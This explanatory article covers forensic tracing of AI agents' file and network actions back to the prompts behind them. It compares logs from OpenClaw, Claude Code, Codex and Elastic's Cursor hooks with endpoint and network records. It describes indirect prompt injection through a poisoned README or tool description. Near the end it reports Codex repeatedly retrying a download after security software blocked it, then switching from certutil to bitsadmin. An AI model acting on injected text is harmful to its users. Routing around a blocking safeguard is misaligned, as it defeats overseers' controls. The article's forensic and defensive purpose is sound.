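# Tracing an AI agent's file and network activity back to the prompt that caused it

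## How a prompt becomes a file change or a network connection

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a command shell, a file editor or a browser. People give agents tasks in ordinary language ("fix the failing tests"), and the agents carry them out on real computers by editing files, starting programs and contacting servers. This activity can leave two sets of records. The session record, mainly the transcript, is kept on the agent's side and contains prompts, responses, tool requests and their results. The system record contains the processes, file events, connections and logins recorded by the operating system, security sensors, the network and remote services. Usually neither record contains a pointer to the other. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found only a few logging systems that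 combine the agent's own records with observation from outside.

Linking means matching an entry in the system record to the tool request, model response or prompt that led to it. Investigators need to do this when, for example, a file disappears or a laptop contacts a server that nobody recognises. The central question in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, is what the agent did as opposed to what its user requested, knew or intended. The originating prompt is the text to which an investigator traces an action back. People disagree about which text counts as the originating prompt, because the user's message is only one of many things the model reads.

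### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools called in the model's output, and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is a harness. OpenAI's Codex is also one.

The loop starts when the harness builds the context, which is all the text the model receives before a response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context contains when Codex runs on a user's own machine. The user's sentence comes last, after a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network connections a shell command may use), any instructions from the configuration file, further instructions from several other sources, and a note giving the working directory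 and the type of shell. The harness also sends tool definitions and a block of standing instructions. OpenAI's server then arranges all this into the final prompt and adds its own system message, so the harness does not have the exact text the model receives. Claude Code also inserts material as it works, such as a note that a file has changed on disk. Anthropic advises that if the model follows a rule the user never wrote, the rule may have come from one of these insertions.

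The model then responds with a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or read a file. A shell call in Codex contains the tool's name, the command, the working directory and an identifier. The response may also come with a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards a response. Outsiders seldom see that text in full. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's API does not expose the raw reasoning. Codex receives a summary and an encrypted block. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full trace, along with a summary or no readable text.

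Next the harness runs the tool call, if its permission rules allow. For a shell command, it starts a process, which is a running copy of a program, through the operating system. That process can start others, which can start more. This chain of parent and child processes, called the process ancestry, shows which program started which. Some tool calls start no process on the user's machine. An editing tool can write the file from inside the harness's own process, and Codex's web search runs as a service on OpenAI's side.

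Finally, the harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again with all the earlier material still included. A README file that the agent read twenty steps ago is therefore still part of the input, at least until the context approaches its size limit and the harness replaces older material with a summary. The loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request. Investigators comparing products may find the word "turn" used in different ways. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the final reply, while Anthropic uses it in its Agent SDK documentation for a single pass through the loop.

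An agent may have a tool that starts another agent. This subagent does part of the task in its own context, with its own system prompt, and Anthropic notes that it returns only a summary. The parent's context then contains the assignment and the summary, but not the commands the subagent ran.

### An invented session

The following example is invented, including its file names, process numbers and times. A developer asks a coding agent to add retry logic to a download script and run the tests. The agent reads the project's README, edits the script and runs the test command. The tests start a process that contacts an unfamiliar server.

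| Time | Session record | System record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:50 | | Process 4180 starts: the harness |
| 14:02:07 | User's message: "Add retry logic to download.py and run the tests" | |
| 14:02:11 | Tool call c1: shell, `cat README.md` | 4180 starts 4212: `cat README.md` |
| 14:02:12 | Result of c1: the README, with the line "Run ./run_tests.sh before each commit" | |
| 14:02:38 | Tool call c2: edit `download.py` | 4180 writes `download.py` |
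| 14:02:52 | Tool call c3: shell, `./run_tests.sh` | 4180 starts 4231: `./run_tests.sh` |
| 14:02:54 | | 4231 starts 4236: `python tests/warm_cache.py` |
| 14:02:55 | | 4236 connects to 203.0.113.77, port 443 |
| 14:03:09 | Result of c3: "14 passed", exit code 0 | |

The right-hand column could come from an endpoint sensor, which is security software that reports a computer's process, file and network events (vendors often call it EDR), or from eBPF. eBPF is a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and is used here only to observe events.

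The two columns share one clock, which makes the case look easier than it would be in practice, where the records are stored in different places and often belong to different people. The session record contains a passing test run but no trace of a server. The system record contains the server and the process that contacted it, but not the developer's request or the text of the README. Even together, the records don't establish whether anything bad happened. The script `warm_cache.py` might fetch test data from a legitimate mirror, or somebody might have planted the script.

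### From the connection back to an author

To trace the connection to its origin, an investigator has to link it to a process, the process to a tool call, the tool call to a model response, the response to the text that prompted it, and that text to whoever wrote it. Each link needs its own evidence.

To tie the connection to process 4236, an investigator needs a record, made on the machine when the connection happened, that identifies both the process and the connection. A firewall log or the remote server's log typically gives an address and a time, which are enough to find the computer but not the program. The investigator also needs the process's start time, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

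The parent of process 4236 is 4231, whose parent is the harness, 4180. This ancestry links the connection to the agent, but not to a specific request. We can match it to tool call c3 because the command `./run_tests.sh` appears in both records in the same second. If two agents had been running the same tests under one harness, the command and time might have matched both. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of match.

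Tracing a tool call back to the model response that requested it is usually the most reliable step, provided the session record is intact, because the harness records identifiers for it. Codex and OpenClaw each store a call and its result under the same call identifier, and in Anthropic's SDK all the messages from one response share a message ID. However, the SDK also supports hooks, which are pieces of code that an operator installs to run at set points in the loop. A hook can change a tool call before the call runs, so the command the shell received can differ from the one the model requested, and an investigator needs a copy of both.

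No identifier links the response to the text that prompted it. The model received the whole context, and the session record has no field for which passage mattered. In the invented session, at least two passages are relevant to c3, the developer's "run the tests" and the README line that supplies the command. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agent runs, treats this kind of dependence as something people have to infer rather than read from a log. The order of the steps does not establish it. An investigator would have to, for instance, replay the run with a passage removed or track how information flowed through the run. Replay needs the context from that moment, which Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store. A reasoning trace that mentions the README would help somewhat, but the survey classifies a model's stated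 rationale as self-report, the weakest grade of evidence in its scheme.

An attacker can exploit the same link through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no built-in separation between data and instructions and only predicts the next piece of text. A malicious line in the README would enter the context as the legitimate one did, inside the result of c1, and the transcript would have the same structure.

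The investigator must still find out who wrote the text. The labels in a session record are misleading evidence of this. Codex files its note about the working directory under the role "user", and Anthropic's SDK wraps tool results in an object called `UserMessage`. In OpenClaw, the task that a parent agent gives a subagent can appear in the subagent's transcript as a user's message, although no person typed it. The channel through which the text arrived is better evidence. For example, a Telegram message to OpenClaw carries a header with the sender's display name, handle and numeric ID. For the README line, an investigator would check the project's version history to find the account that added it, and would then have to establish who was using that account.

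### Why reading the program is not enough

An investigator can often find out why ordinary software acted by reading its code. If a backup tool deletes a folder, the code contains the condition that led to the deletion, and the same input will normally cause it again. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent instead receives its purpose in natural language, which the model turns into actions only at run time.

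The invented session contains both sorts of software. `warm_cache.py` is an ordinary script, so anyone who still has the file can open it and look for the code that contacts the server. The harness is also ordinary software, and OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex. Reading a harness's code shows how any tool call becomes a process, but not why the model generated the call to `./run_tests.sh` at 14:02:52. The model computed that call from its numerical weights and several thousand words of context, so there is no line of code to look up, and a second run on the same text might produce a different call.

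Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces on disk in a similar way, separating those that rule-based components produce from those that exist only because of a model's planning and choices. This division shows where code review is useful. For the connection to 203.0.113.77, it makes sense to investigate the script before the model.

### What happened, what caused it, and who answers for it

Reports on agent incidents tend to run these questions together, and an answer to one can pass for an answer to all of them.

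Process 4236 connected to 203.0.113.77 at 14:02:55, it descended from the command in c3, and the model issued c3. Checking all three statements requires both records, but one record is enough to check some of them.

The connection had several causes, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. Without the developer's request, there would have been no test run. Without `warm_cache.py`, the tests would have run but contacted nobody, at least not from that script. Deleting the README line might have changed nothing, since the agent could have listed the folder and found `run_tests.sh` itself. The records alone do not show whether it would have. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that stores durable links from a model call through a tool to a system call. These links express recorded structure, and the paper does not claim that they show what in the text caused a call. For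 that, it refers to AttriGuard, a system that replays a run under altered conditions to infer whether a tool call stems from the user's intent or from untrusted material.

Responsibility for the connection depends on cause, permission, duty and what each person could have known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that holding a particular agent or step responsible already involves a causal claim, and that a log can show that a subagent sent a message but not that things would have gone differently without it. Causing the connection does not by itself make someone responsible. The developer's request was a cause, but few people would blame the developer for a server address in somebody else's test script. Records of permission would help, but Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging systems keep them less consistently than inputs and outputs.

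Approval is also a weak guide. In Claude Code's automatic mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking anyone, so no one may have looked at `./run_tests.sh` before it ran. In manual mode, the developer would probably have approved a request to run it. That request would have shown the test script's name but nothing about a server.

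## What the agent's own software records

A session record usually consists of several files on the agent's machine, plus any events the operator chose to export to a central server. How much of it an investigator finds depends on the product, and often on settings that someone had to change before the incident. OpenClaw is a useful first example because Gruber and Hilgert examined its files systematically.

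### How the OpenClaw study worked

People install OpenClaw on their own computer or server and send it requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Its main process, the gateway, runs all the time. It acts as the harness, since it passes incoming messages to the agent and runs the agent's tools.

Gruber and Hilgert wanted to know which traces each kind of activity leaves on disk. They first read OpenClaw's source code to find likely storage locations. They then installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux, set it up and sent requests to the agent, saving an image of the whole disk before and after each action. A script compared consecutive images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out changes caused by background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what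 they had typed.

The researchers knew exactly what they had asked the agent to do, so they could tell which action had produced which trace. This is seldom possible in a real case. The study covers only files on disk, not memory or network traffic, and only one operating system. OpenClaw's code was changing quickly at the time, so some paths and field names will probably differ in later versions.

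Nearly everything was in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory. These are the main locations, relative to that folder except for the last:

| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier settings for models, channels and permissions |
| `workspace/*.md` | The agent's persona, a profile of the user, and long-term memory |
| `workspace/memory/` | Daily memory notes |
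| `agents/<id>/sessions/sessions.json` | An index of sessions, with settings for each |
| `agents/<id>/sessions/<sessionId>.jsonl` | The transcripts |
| `media/inbound/` | Images, voice notes and other files from the user |
| `cron/` | Scheduled tasks and the history of their runs |
| `subagents/runs.json` | A register of subagents |
| `/tmp/openclaw/` | The runtime log |

### Inside a transcript

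Gruber and Hilgert consider the transcript the richest of these files. It is in JSONL format, so each line is a separate JSON object, a set of named fields. The first line contains the session's identifier, its creation time and the working directory. The later lines contain messages, settings changes and other events. Each of these has an `id` and a `parentId`, which link the entries and preserve the structure of the conversation.

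A tool call is a block in one of the model's messages, with the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments. The result is in a later entry, which repeats the identifier in a field called `toolCallId` and includes the output, an error flag and a timestamp. Results of shell commands may also include the duration and exit code. If the developer in the invented session had been using OpenClaw, c3 would appear as a call to the `exec` tool with the argument `./run_tests.sh`. Its result would have the same identifier, the text "14 passed", exit code 0 and a duration of about 17,000 milliseconds.

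OpenClaw also assigns a `runId` to each run, which is the agent's handling of a single user interaction. The runtime log records the `runId` and the `toolCallId` together whenever a tool starts or finishes. To find everything the agent did for one message, an investigator can take a `toolCallId` from the transcript, find the matching `runId` in the log, and search for other calls with that `runId`. But OpenClaw deletes the log quickly, and without it the investigator has to rely on the order of entries in the transcript.

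Some of the agent's work happens outside the main conversation. When the agent starts a subagent, the parent's transcript contains a `sessions_spawn` call with the task and the child's session identifier, which can be used to find the child's transcript. A scheduled task may run in the main session or in its own session. Someone who reads only the main transcript could therefore miss that the agent deleted a file overnight.

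The transcript also contains material the user may never have seen. With models that mark their reasoning with tags, such as Google's Gemini, OpenClaw sends the user only the final text, without the tool details. A transcript that records a deletion is therefore good evidence that the agent requested it, but not that the user knew about it.

### Five groups of artifacts

Gruber and Hilgert sort their findings into five groups, which they call planes, and compare OpenClaw with two other systems. Walker and colleagues had studied the first, AutoGen, which is Microsoft's framework for building groups of cooperating agents. Dragonas and colleagues had studied the second, the ChatGPT mobile app, which is a chat program rather than an agent.

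| Group | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning traces, as far as the model's provider returns them | None recovered | None on the phone |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions, system prompt and model settings in scripts | Preferences, account details, custom instructions |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory notes, user profile, search index | Conversation held only in memory | Stored conversations |
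| Communication and input/output | Messages and attachments | Encrypted traffic to OpenAI | Messages, voice recordings, uploads |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks, subagent register | None recovered | Almost nothing beyond the conversation |

Gruber and Hilgert took the lists of artifacts from the two earlier studies of AutoGen and the ChatGPT app and checked whether each item fitted one of their groups. They did not examine either program themselves. Every item fitted, but this is fairly weak support for the scheme because the groups are broad enough to include almost anything.

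The empty cells are more informative, but they have different explanations. The ChatGPT app runs no tools on the phone, so it has no tool calls to record there. AutoGen's agents do act, yet its record has the same gaps. Walker and colleagues had not treated reasoning traces or structured action records as kinds of evidence to look for, and AutoGen had deprecated its runtime logging after version 0.2. Some AutoGen installations may therefore keep such records despite the empty cells. The scheme is probably most useful as a checklist that helps investigators avoid overlooking unfamiliar kinds of files.

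### What Claude Code and Codex keep and export

Claude Code and Codex both write transcripts to the user's disk. Claude Code stores its transcripts as JSONL files under `~/.claude/projects/` and links their entries through a `parentUuid` field, much as OpenClaw does. Anthropic treats the format as internal and changes it between versions, so a script that reads one version's transcripts may fail on the next version's. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex saves transcripts under `~/.codex` unless the user turns this off.

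Transcripts spread across hundreds of laptops are hard to search, so both products can also send events to a central server as they happen. They use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs, measurements and traces from software. A trace here is a timed tree of operations, not a reasoning trace. This export is off by default in both products.

When it is enabled, Claude Code sends an event for each prompt with the prompt's length and a placeholder in place of its text, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. It redacts the model's responses in the same way. A tool event contains the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the sizes of its input and output, but not the command itself. In the invented session, c3 would appear as a successful 17-second use of Bash, so an investigator trying to match it to process 4231 could compare the times but not the commands.

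Separate settings add prompt text, response text and tool call details. Even with these on, Claude Code shortens any tool argument longer than 512 characters, so an exported copy of a long script may lack the line that caused the activity.

Codex also redacts prompts by default, though its tool-result events include a snippet of the output. Pydantic, which runs a service that can receive these exports, tells its users to expect "[REDACTED]" in place of the prompt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* notes that if the command-line version of Codex runs with network access off, its events cannot reach the collecting server. Network access is off by default, so an operator who enables export also has to allow that connection.

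OpenAI advises operators to redact prompt text unless their policy permits storing it, because prompts can include source code and sensitive data. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a configuration for the company's own staff with prompt logging switched on. When an endpoint sensor reports something unusual about Codex, an AI triage agent looks through the Codex logs for the user's original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network decisions. The security team then reviews the triage agent's analysis.

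OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, and defenders have to work out why. Recording the prompt too helps them do that. If the user asked for a test run and the sensor reports one, there may be little left to investigate. But the prompt is evidence of what the user wanted. The model may have acted on something else it read, such as the README line in the invented session.

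### Whether one identifier covers a whole prompt

Claude Code comes closest to offering a ready-made link from an action back to a user's message. It attaches an identifier, `prompt.id`, to each prompt and to every exported event that follows, up to the next prompt. Filtering by one `prompt.id` returns the prompt event, the requests to the model and the tool results. Other identifiers link an event to its entry in the transcript. For example, `tool_use_id` is the same in the exported event, the transcript and the data that hooks receive.

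The grouping depends on sequence, so all three calls in the invented session would have the same `prompt.id`, whichever text the model was responding to. Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns it starts on its own, so a prompt event doesn't always mean that a person typed something. If a subagent is still running when the user sends another message, an investigator should test how that version of Claude Code labels the subagent's later events. Recent versions attach identifiers for the subagent and its parent, which would help separate the two lines of work.

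For Codex, OpenAI lists the metadata on exported events, which includes a conversation identifier for the whole session but no identifier for a single prompt. Codex provides a turn identifier separately, to some hooks and to a program that an operator can have it run at the end of each turn. That program also receives the user messages that led to the turn. A company could use the program and hooks to build its own log with one identifier per turn. It would first have to check which tools the hooks cover, because in at least one version of Codex the hooks before and after tool calls ran only for shell commands.

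OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define shared field names so that the same software can read exports from different products. Claude Code's traces use several of them for model requests, including `gen_ai.system` for the provider, `gen_ai.request.model` for the model and `gen_ai.response.id` for the response. `prompt.id` is not one of these shared names, so investigators have to write a separate search for each product to find everything done for one prompt.

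Claude Code's events record the source of each permission decision, such as a person's answer to a prompt, a hook or "config". "Config" covers many possibilities, including a saved rule, the permission mode and the automatic classifier. It also covers calls that a person allowed earlier for the rest of the session, so it does not always mean that nobody was involved. Newer versions add the classifier's verdict, which makes it easier to tell when software alone approved a call.

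According to Anthropic, exported events also don't name the machine the session ran on, although an administrator can add a name. This makes linking harder, because a process number such as 4231 can't identify a process unless the machine is known.

### Elastic's log of Cursor activity

A company can also build its own log with hooks. In *13 million tool calls*, Elastic, a search and security software company, describes how it did this for Cursor, an AI code editor that hundreds of Elastic's developers use. Cursor runs a 280-line shell script at set points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit, and passes it a description of the event. The script adds one line to a local JSONL file, and monitoring software already on the machine forwards the line to a central database.

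Elastic rolled this out in May 2026. In the first two months, it collected more than 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of tool calls must be lower, because the script also logs sessions starting and ending, and a single shell command can produce one event before it runs, one after, and one for the completed tool call. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the company. Elastic also found more than 300 servers in the log using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Most of these servers had only one or two users.

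One sample entry, for the command `npm test`, contains:

- the time, the user's name and email address, and the name of the computer;
- the agent, the model, and whether the developer used the editor or the command line;
- the session identifier, the hook that fired, and the tool;
- the command, plus fields for a file path, an MCP server and a duration, which are empty in this case;
- the original data from Cursor, under the heading `raw`.

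The main fields in Claude Code's export contain no process number and no identifier for an individual prompt, so an investigator would have to match an entry to an endpoint sensor's events by computer, user, command and time. The default export omits the computer's name and the full command, which are valuable for this matching.

Elastic deliberately left prompts, model responses and file contents out of the collector's logs, and reports that this made the rollout much easier to explain to engineers. Without this content, an agent following a prompt injection would appear in the log only through its actions. If it read a poisoned README, the log would contain only the file path, as it would for a harmless one.

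The `raw` field could undermine this policy. The script copies whatever Cursor supplies, and Elastic values the field because it captures new data as soon as Cursor adds it. If a later version of Cursor added prompt text, the log would presumably include it even though nobody at Elastic had decided to collect prompts.

Two faults in Elastic's deployment stopped data collection without producing an error. Cursor splits the path of a hook script at spaces, so a script in the standard macOS folder `Application Support` never ran. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so machines sent nothing when developers hadn't restarted the editor, even though Elastic's deployment tools reported success everywhere. Elastic then changed the tools to prompt developers to restart it.

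Elastic's early log format was also hard to search. The company at first stored the user's identity and the raw data, expecting to sort out the rest later, so the same command could appear in different places depending on the type of event. Elastic then added separate fields for the command, path and tool.

The design leaves gaps in the log. For some events, Cursor waits for the script's permission before going ahead, so the script approves the action first and logs it afterwards. If the script crashes, the developer's work continues and the log lacks an entry. That's a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't want to interrupt its engineers, but it makes a missing entry weak evidence that nothing happened. The script also records only the events for which Cursor offers hooks. Linux workstations receive the hooks through Elastic's company account with Cursor, so the collector doesn't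 record developers on those machines who sign in with a personal account.

### What a good session record still lacks

Even a complete, unaltered transcript is not a copy of what the model received. OpenClaw inserts the long-term memory file, `MEMORY.md`, directly into the system prompt, so the text can reach the model without a tool call that would record it in the transcript. OpenClaw's session index sometimes lists the inserted files and their lengths, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this list does not persist reliably. It may also describe only the latest state of a session that lasted for days.

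The transcript can also contain more than the model received. When OpenClaw replaces older context with a summary, it marks the place in the transcript. The earlier messages may still be in the file, but the model no longer receives them in full. An investigator who finds a user's warning early in a transcript has to check whether a summary replaced it before the action in question.

The transcript doesn't record edits made outside the agent's tools. If a user deletes a line from a memory file in a text editor, the copy on disk may no longer contain an instruction that the model read last week. The file's modification time can show that something changed, but the old text can't be recovered from it. If the agent made the changes itself, its read, write and edit calls may be enough to reconstruct earlier versions.

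Investigators can easily overlook tool descriptions, the text the harness sends to tell the model what each tool does. A misleading description could steer the model as a misleading README could. OpenClaw's session index may list the names of the available tools, but it doesn't keep their full descriptions. The runtime log can help establish which tools were available, but its entries have no session identifier, so an investigator has to match them to a session by time.

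Claude Code has a setting that fills much of this gap by saving the complete body of every request to the model, including the system prompt, messages and tool definitions. The saved copy omits the model's earlier reasoning. In recent versions, an index connects each response in the transcript to the matching request file. For c3, an investigator could find the response that contained the call, open the matching request file and read what Claude Code had sent.

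This is the best record of context that any of these products offers, but the setting is off by default, with good reason. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the files grow quickly. A session with 200 requests averaging 400 kilobytes would take up 80 megabytes. The files would also contain any password or customer record that the agent had read. Another mode needs less storage and puts the bodies in the exported events, but it cuts each one off at about 60 kilobytes by default. Requests in a long session soon exceed that limit.

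None of these settings captures everything a command does after it starts. The harness receives only what the command returns. Because `warm_cache.py` printed nothing when it made its connection, the connection would be missing from the transcript, the exported events and the saved request bodies. A hook log like Elastic's would contain `./run_tests.sh` but not the connection. All of these records would also omit any file that the tests wrote or deleted without reporting it in their output.

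Codex offers a partial exception for network traffic. An operator can route this traffic through a proxy that allows or blocks each destination, and the rules also apply to programs that a command starts. Codex can export the proxy's decisions as events, so the agent's own logs could contain the attempt to reach 203.0.113.77. Claude Code's tracing feature instead passes an identifier to each shell command, which child programs can attach to their own reports. This works only for programs written to use the identifier, and few test scripts are written that way.

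The table below compares a full transcript, events exported with default settings, a hook log like Elastic's, and Claude Code's saved requests and responses.

| Question | Transcript | Exported events | Hook log | Saved requests and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user type? | Yes | No, only its length | No | Yes |
| What command did the model request? | Yes | Not in Claude Code | Yes, unless a hook changed it | Yes |
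| Which calls followed one user message? | Usually, from the order of entries | Yes in Claude Code; Codex identifies only the conversation | Only the session | Usually, from the conversation history |
| Did a person approve the call? | Depends on the product | Sometimes | No | No |
| On which computer did it happen? | The one holding the file, unless somebody moved it | Not in Claude Code | Yes | The one holding the files, unless somebody moved them |
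| What text did the harness send to the model? | Only part of it | No | No | Yes, except earlier reasoning |
| Which files or servers did a command's child processes touch? | Only if the output mentions them | No | No | Only if the output mentions them |
| Which passage led the model to make the call? | No | No | No | No, but they contain the text needed to test it |

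## What the computer and the network record, and whose name appears

The transcript of the invented session does not show the connection to 203.0.113.77, so an investigator would check the system record. Most sources in that record attach an account name to each event. On a developer's laptop, that name is normally the developer's, whether the developer or the agent acted.

### Processes and files

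When a program starts, an endpoint sensor typically records the time, the program's location on disk, its command line, the account it runs under, its process number and its parent process. Agents do much of their work through shell commands, so these events can be very informative.

A command line contains only what a program received when it started. For example, `python tests/warm_cache.py` doesn't name a server, so if the script connected to one, the connection would appear only in later events from the same process.

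File events identify the process that created, changed, renamed or deleted a file, but they usually omit the contents. To find out what changed in `download.py`, an investigator would need the version history or a backup.

Sensors often cover reads less thoroughly than writes, which is a problem because agents act on what they read. Elastic's detection rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* raises an alert when a process named `claude`, `cursor`, `codex` or one of about twenty other AI programs opens, creates or modifies a sensitive file, such as a browser's password database. On Linux, the rule receives only file-creation events, so an agent could read an existing password database without triggering it. The rule also matches the name of the process that opens the file, so if Claude Code runs `cat credentials` in a shell, the process is `cat`, which isn't on the list.

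In the invented session, the agent read the README by running `cat README.md`, so the process event contains the file's name. If the harness had used a built-in reading tool instead, no new process would have started, and a sensor that ignores reads would have recorded nothing.

### Network traffic and encryption

An endpoint sensor can record which process opened a connection, along with the remote address, port and time. Before connecting, a program usually looks up the numerical address for a server's name. A log of these lookups could supply the name behind 203.0.113.77, which would probably be easier to investigate than the number. But a lookup doesn't prove that a connection followed, and a computer that has stored an earlier result may not repeat the lookup. A log from the company's name server may identify the computer that made the lookup but not the program.

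Most web traffic, including traffic to model providers, uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the content. An observer on the network can record the addresses, the timing and the amount of data sent each way. The server's name is often visible too, because many programs send it unencrypted at the start of a connection, in a field called Server Name Indication. For process 4236, a large download would fit the theory that the script fetched test data, and a large upload would be more worrying, but neither would show what the data was.

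The same limit applies to traffic between the harness and the model provider. The harness sends a request on each pass through the agent loop, so a burst of traffic to Anthropic or OpenAI at 14:02 suggests that an agent was working then, though the harness may also contact its maker for other reasons, such as updates. The traffic doesn't reveal the prompt or the response. To recover that text, investigators need extra tools, such as a company proxy that decrypts traffic, or software on the machine like AgentSight, which uses eBPF to capture the text before encryption.

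Some of the text that steers an agent may leave no separate network trace. When Codex searches the web through OpenAI's servers, the laptop doesn't connect to the sites whose text reaches the model. If the model runs on the same computer as the agent, there may be no traffic to a model provider.

### Audit logs at remote services

Cloud platforms, code hosts and email services keep their own login and audit logs. An entry usually contains an account, a time, a source address and the requested operation. These logs can fill gaps left by encryption. If the laptop's sensor shows only a connection to a cloud provider, the provider's log may show that the request deleted a database.

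AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, keeps such a log in a service called CloudTrail. The log includes calls to the AWS MCP Server, which connects agents to AWS services.

A remote service can't inspect the laptop's process tree, so its log can't prove which program on the laptop made a request. A whole office may share the source address. Some services also record the name of the client software, but the client supplies that name and can supply a false one.

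### Telling the user from the agent on one computer

Windows identifies each account by a security identifier (SID), and a local agent normally runs under the SID of the person who started it. *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), by the consultancy Security Risk Advisors, describes an attempt to distinguish the agent's actions from the person's using Microsoft Defender, an endpoint sensor. Defender has no field that marks an event as the work of an AI. If a database disappears, an employee can therefore blame the agent, and the account name doesn't show which of them deleted it.

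The firm argues that endpoint data is better evidence than an AI vendor's logs because its source is independent of the agent under investigation. This is a good reason to collect it, but independence doesn't make up for a missing field. The firm addresses this with a scoring system, which it demonstrates on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with a user's desktop files and applications.

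Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) describes six database queries that apply the scores. All six start by finding "seeds", processes that very probably belong to Cowork, then follow the process tree down to the seeds' great-grandchildren and mark the periods when Cowork was active. One query checks for Cowork on a machine, and another displays the tree. Three score file events, process starts and connections, and the last combines the results in a single timeline.

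These are some of the signals and their points:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| The program is `claude.exe` | +35 |
| The program's version information lists Anthropic as the company | +30 |
| The command line contains `mcp__cowork__` | +35 |
| The process is a seed, its child, its grandchild or its great-grandchild | +40, +25, +15 or +8 |
| The event is within 5, 15 or 45 minutes of a seed | +20, +12 or +5 |
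| Claude read or edited the same file within 30 minutes | +25 |
| The account and login session match an active Claude session | +15 |
| The connection goes to an AI vendor | +35 |
| The program is on a list of noisy background programs | -60 |

The queries cap the total score at 100. An event that scores 90 or more counts as direct local activity by the AI, and one that scores 80 or more counts as direct network activity if there is a network signal. Other events that score at least 50 are "AI-mediated", those that score 30 to 49 need review, and the queries suppress the rest.

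The "AI-mediated" category exists because Cowork can operate other programs through the screen. If Cowork opens Word and edits a document, Defender attributes the change to `winword.exe`. The queries can then detect only circumstantial signs, such as a file that Claude recently read.

Under the published point values, an agent's action and a user's action can both fall into this category with the same score. Suppose Cowork starts a shell, and two minutes later the user opens a document in Word that Cowork has just read. The shell gets 25 points as a child process, 20 for timing and 15 for the matching session, a total of 60. The Word event also gets 60, with 25 points for the file, 20 for timing and 15 for the session. Process ancestry shows that the agent started the shell, but the Word event could be entirely the user's work. An investigator should therefore check the signals behind a score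 before relying on it.

Security Risk Advisors acknowledges that a person could open the same file and receive an "AI-mediated" label. It advises against automatic alerts for this category and lists several other limitations:

- Several AI sessions on one computer can confuse the matching by time.
- Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Defender may show only the Windows process that hosts it, unless the company also collects data from inside.
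- The telltale words in command lines change as Anthropic updates the product, so the firm recommends checking them every quarter.
- Other agents need their own lists of signals.

The firm publishes no error rates, and the weights seem to rest largely on its analysts' judgement. Someone trying to frame the agent could also raise the score fairly easily, because anyone who builds a program can name it `claude.exe` and enter Anthropic as the company in its version information. The system is useful for finding events to examine, but a score of 60 does not mean there is a 60% probability that the agent acted.

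The firm first asks whether the human acted, the AI acted, or the human told the AI to act. Its queries can help with the first two. To establish the third, an investigator needs the session record, because even a perfect match to Cowork's process would not show what the user had asked for.

### When an agent's activity resembles an attack

Security companies write detection rules based on how human attackers and their tools behave. Coding agents now trigger some of these rules during ordinary work, so an alert can start an investigation while giving little indication of whether anyone meant harm.

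*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines seven days of Windows data from June 2026. Sophos counted the machines on which its rules blocked something an AI agent had started. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the count, and rules against suspicious program execution for 28.8%. Among rules that record activity without blocking it, the largest groups were those for evasion of security controls (38.5%) and for communication of the kind attackers use to control a machine (34.0%).

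Sophos gives only shares, without the number of machines or a comparison group of developers who don't use agents. The figures therefore show which rules agents tend to trigger, but not how often, or whether agents trigger them more often than people do. Sophos calls the data a first pass.

Many of the credential hits came from one rule against decrypting the passwords and other secrets that a browser stores. In one example, Claude Code used GStack, a set of add-on skills for agents, to automate a browser. The process tree ran from a shell through two helper programs to PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, which decrypted the browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to block it, because a thief could run the same command.

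In another example, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site, python.org. At 06:47:35, it ran `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often use for downloads because it is already on the machine. Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a different output location, then tried several more variations about ten minutes later. At 06:57:47, it switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool that can download files, and the software blocked that too.

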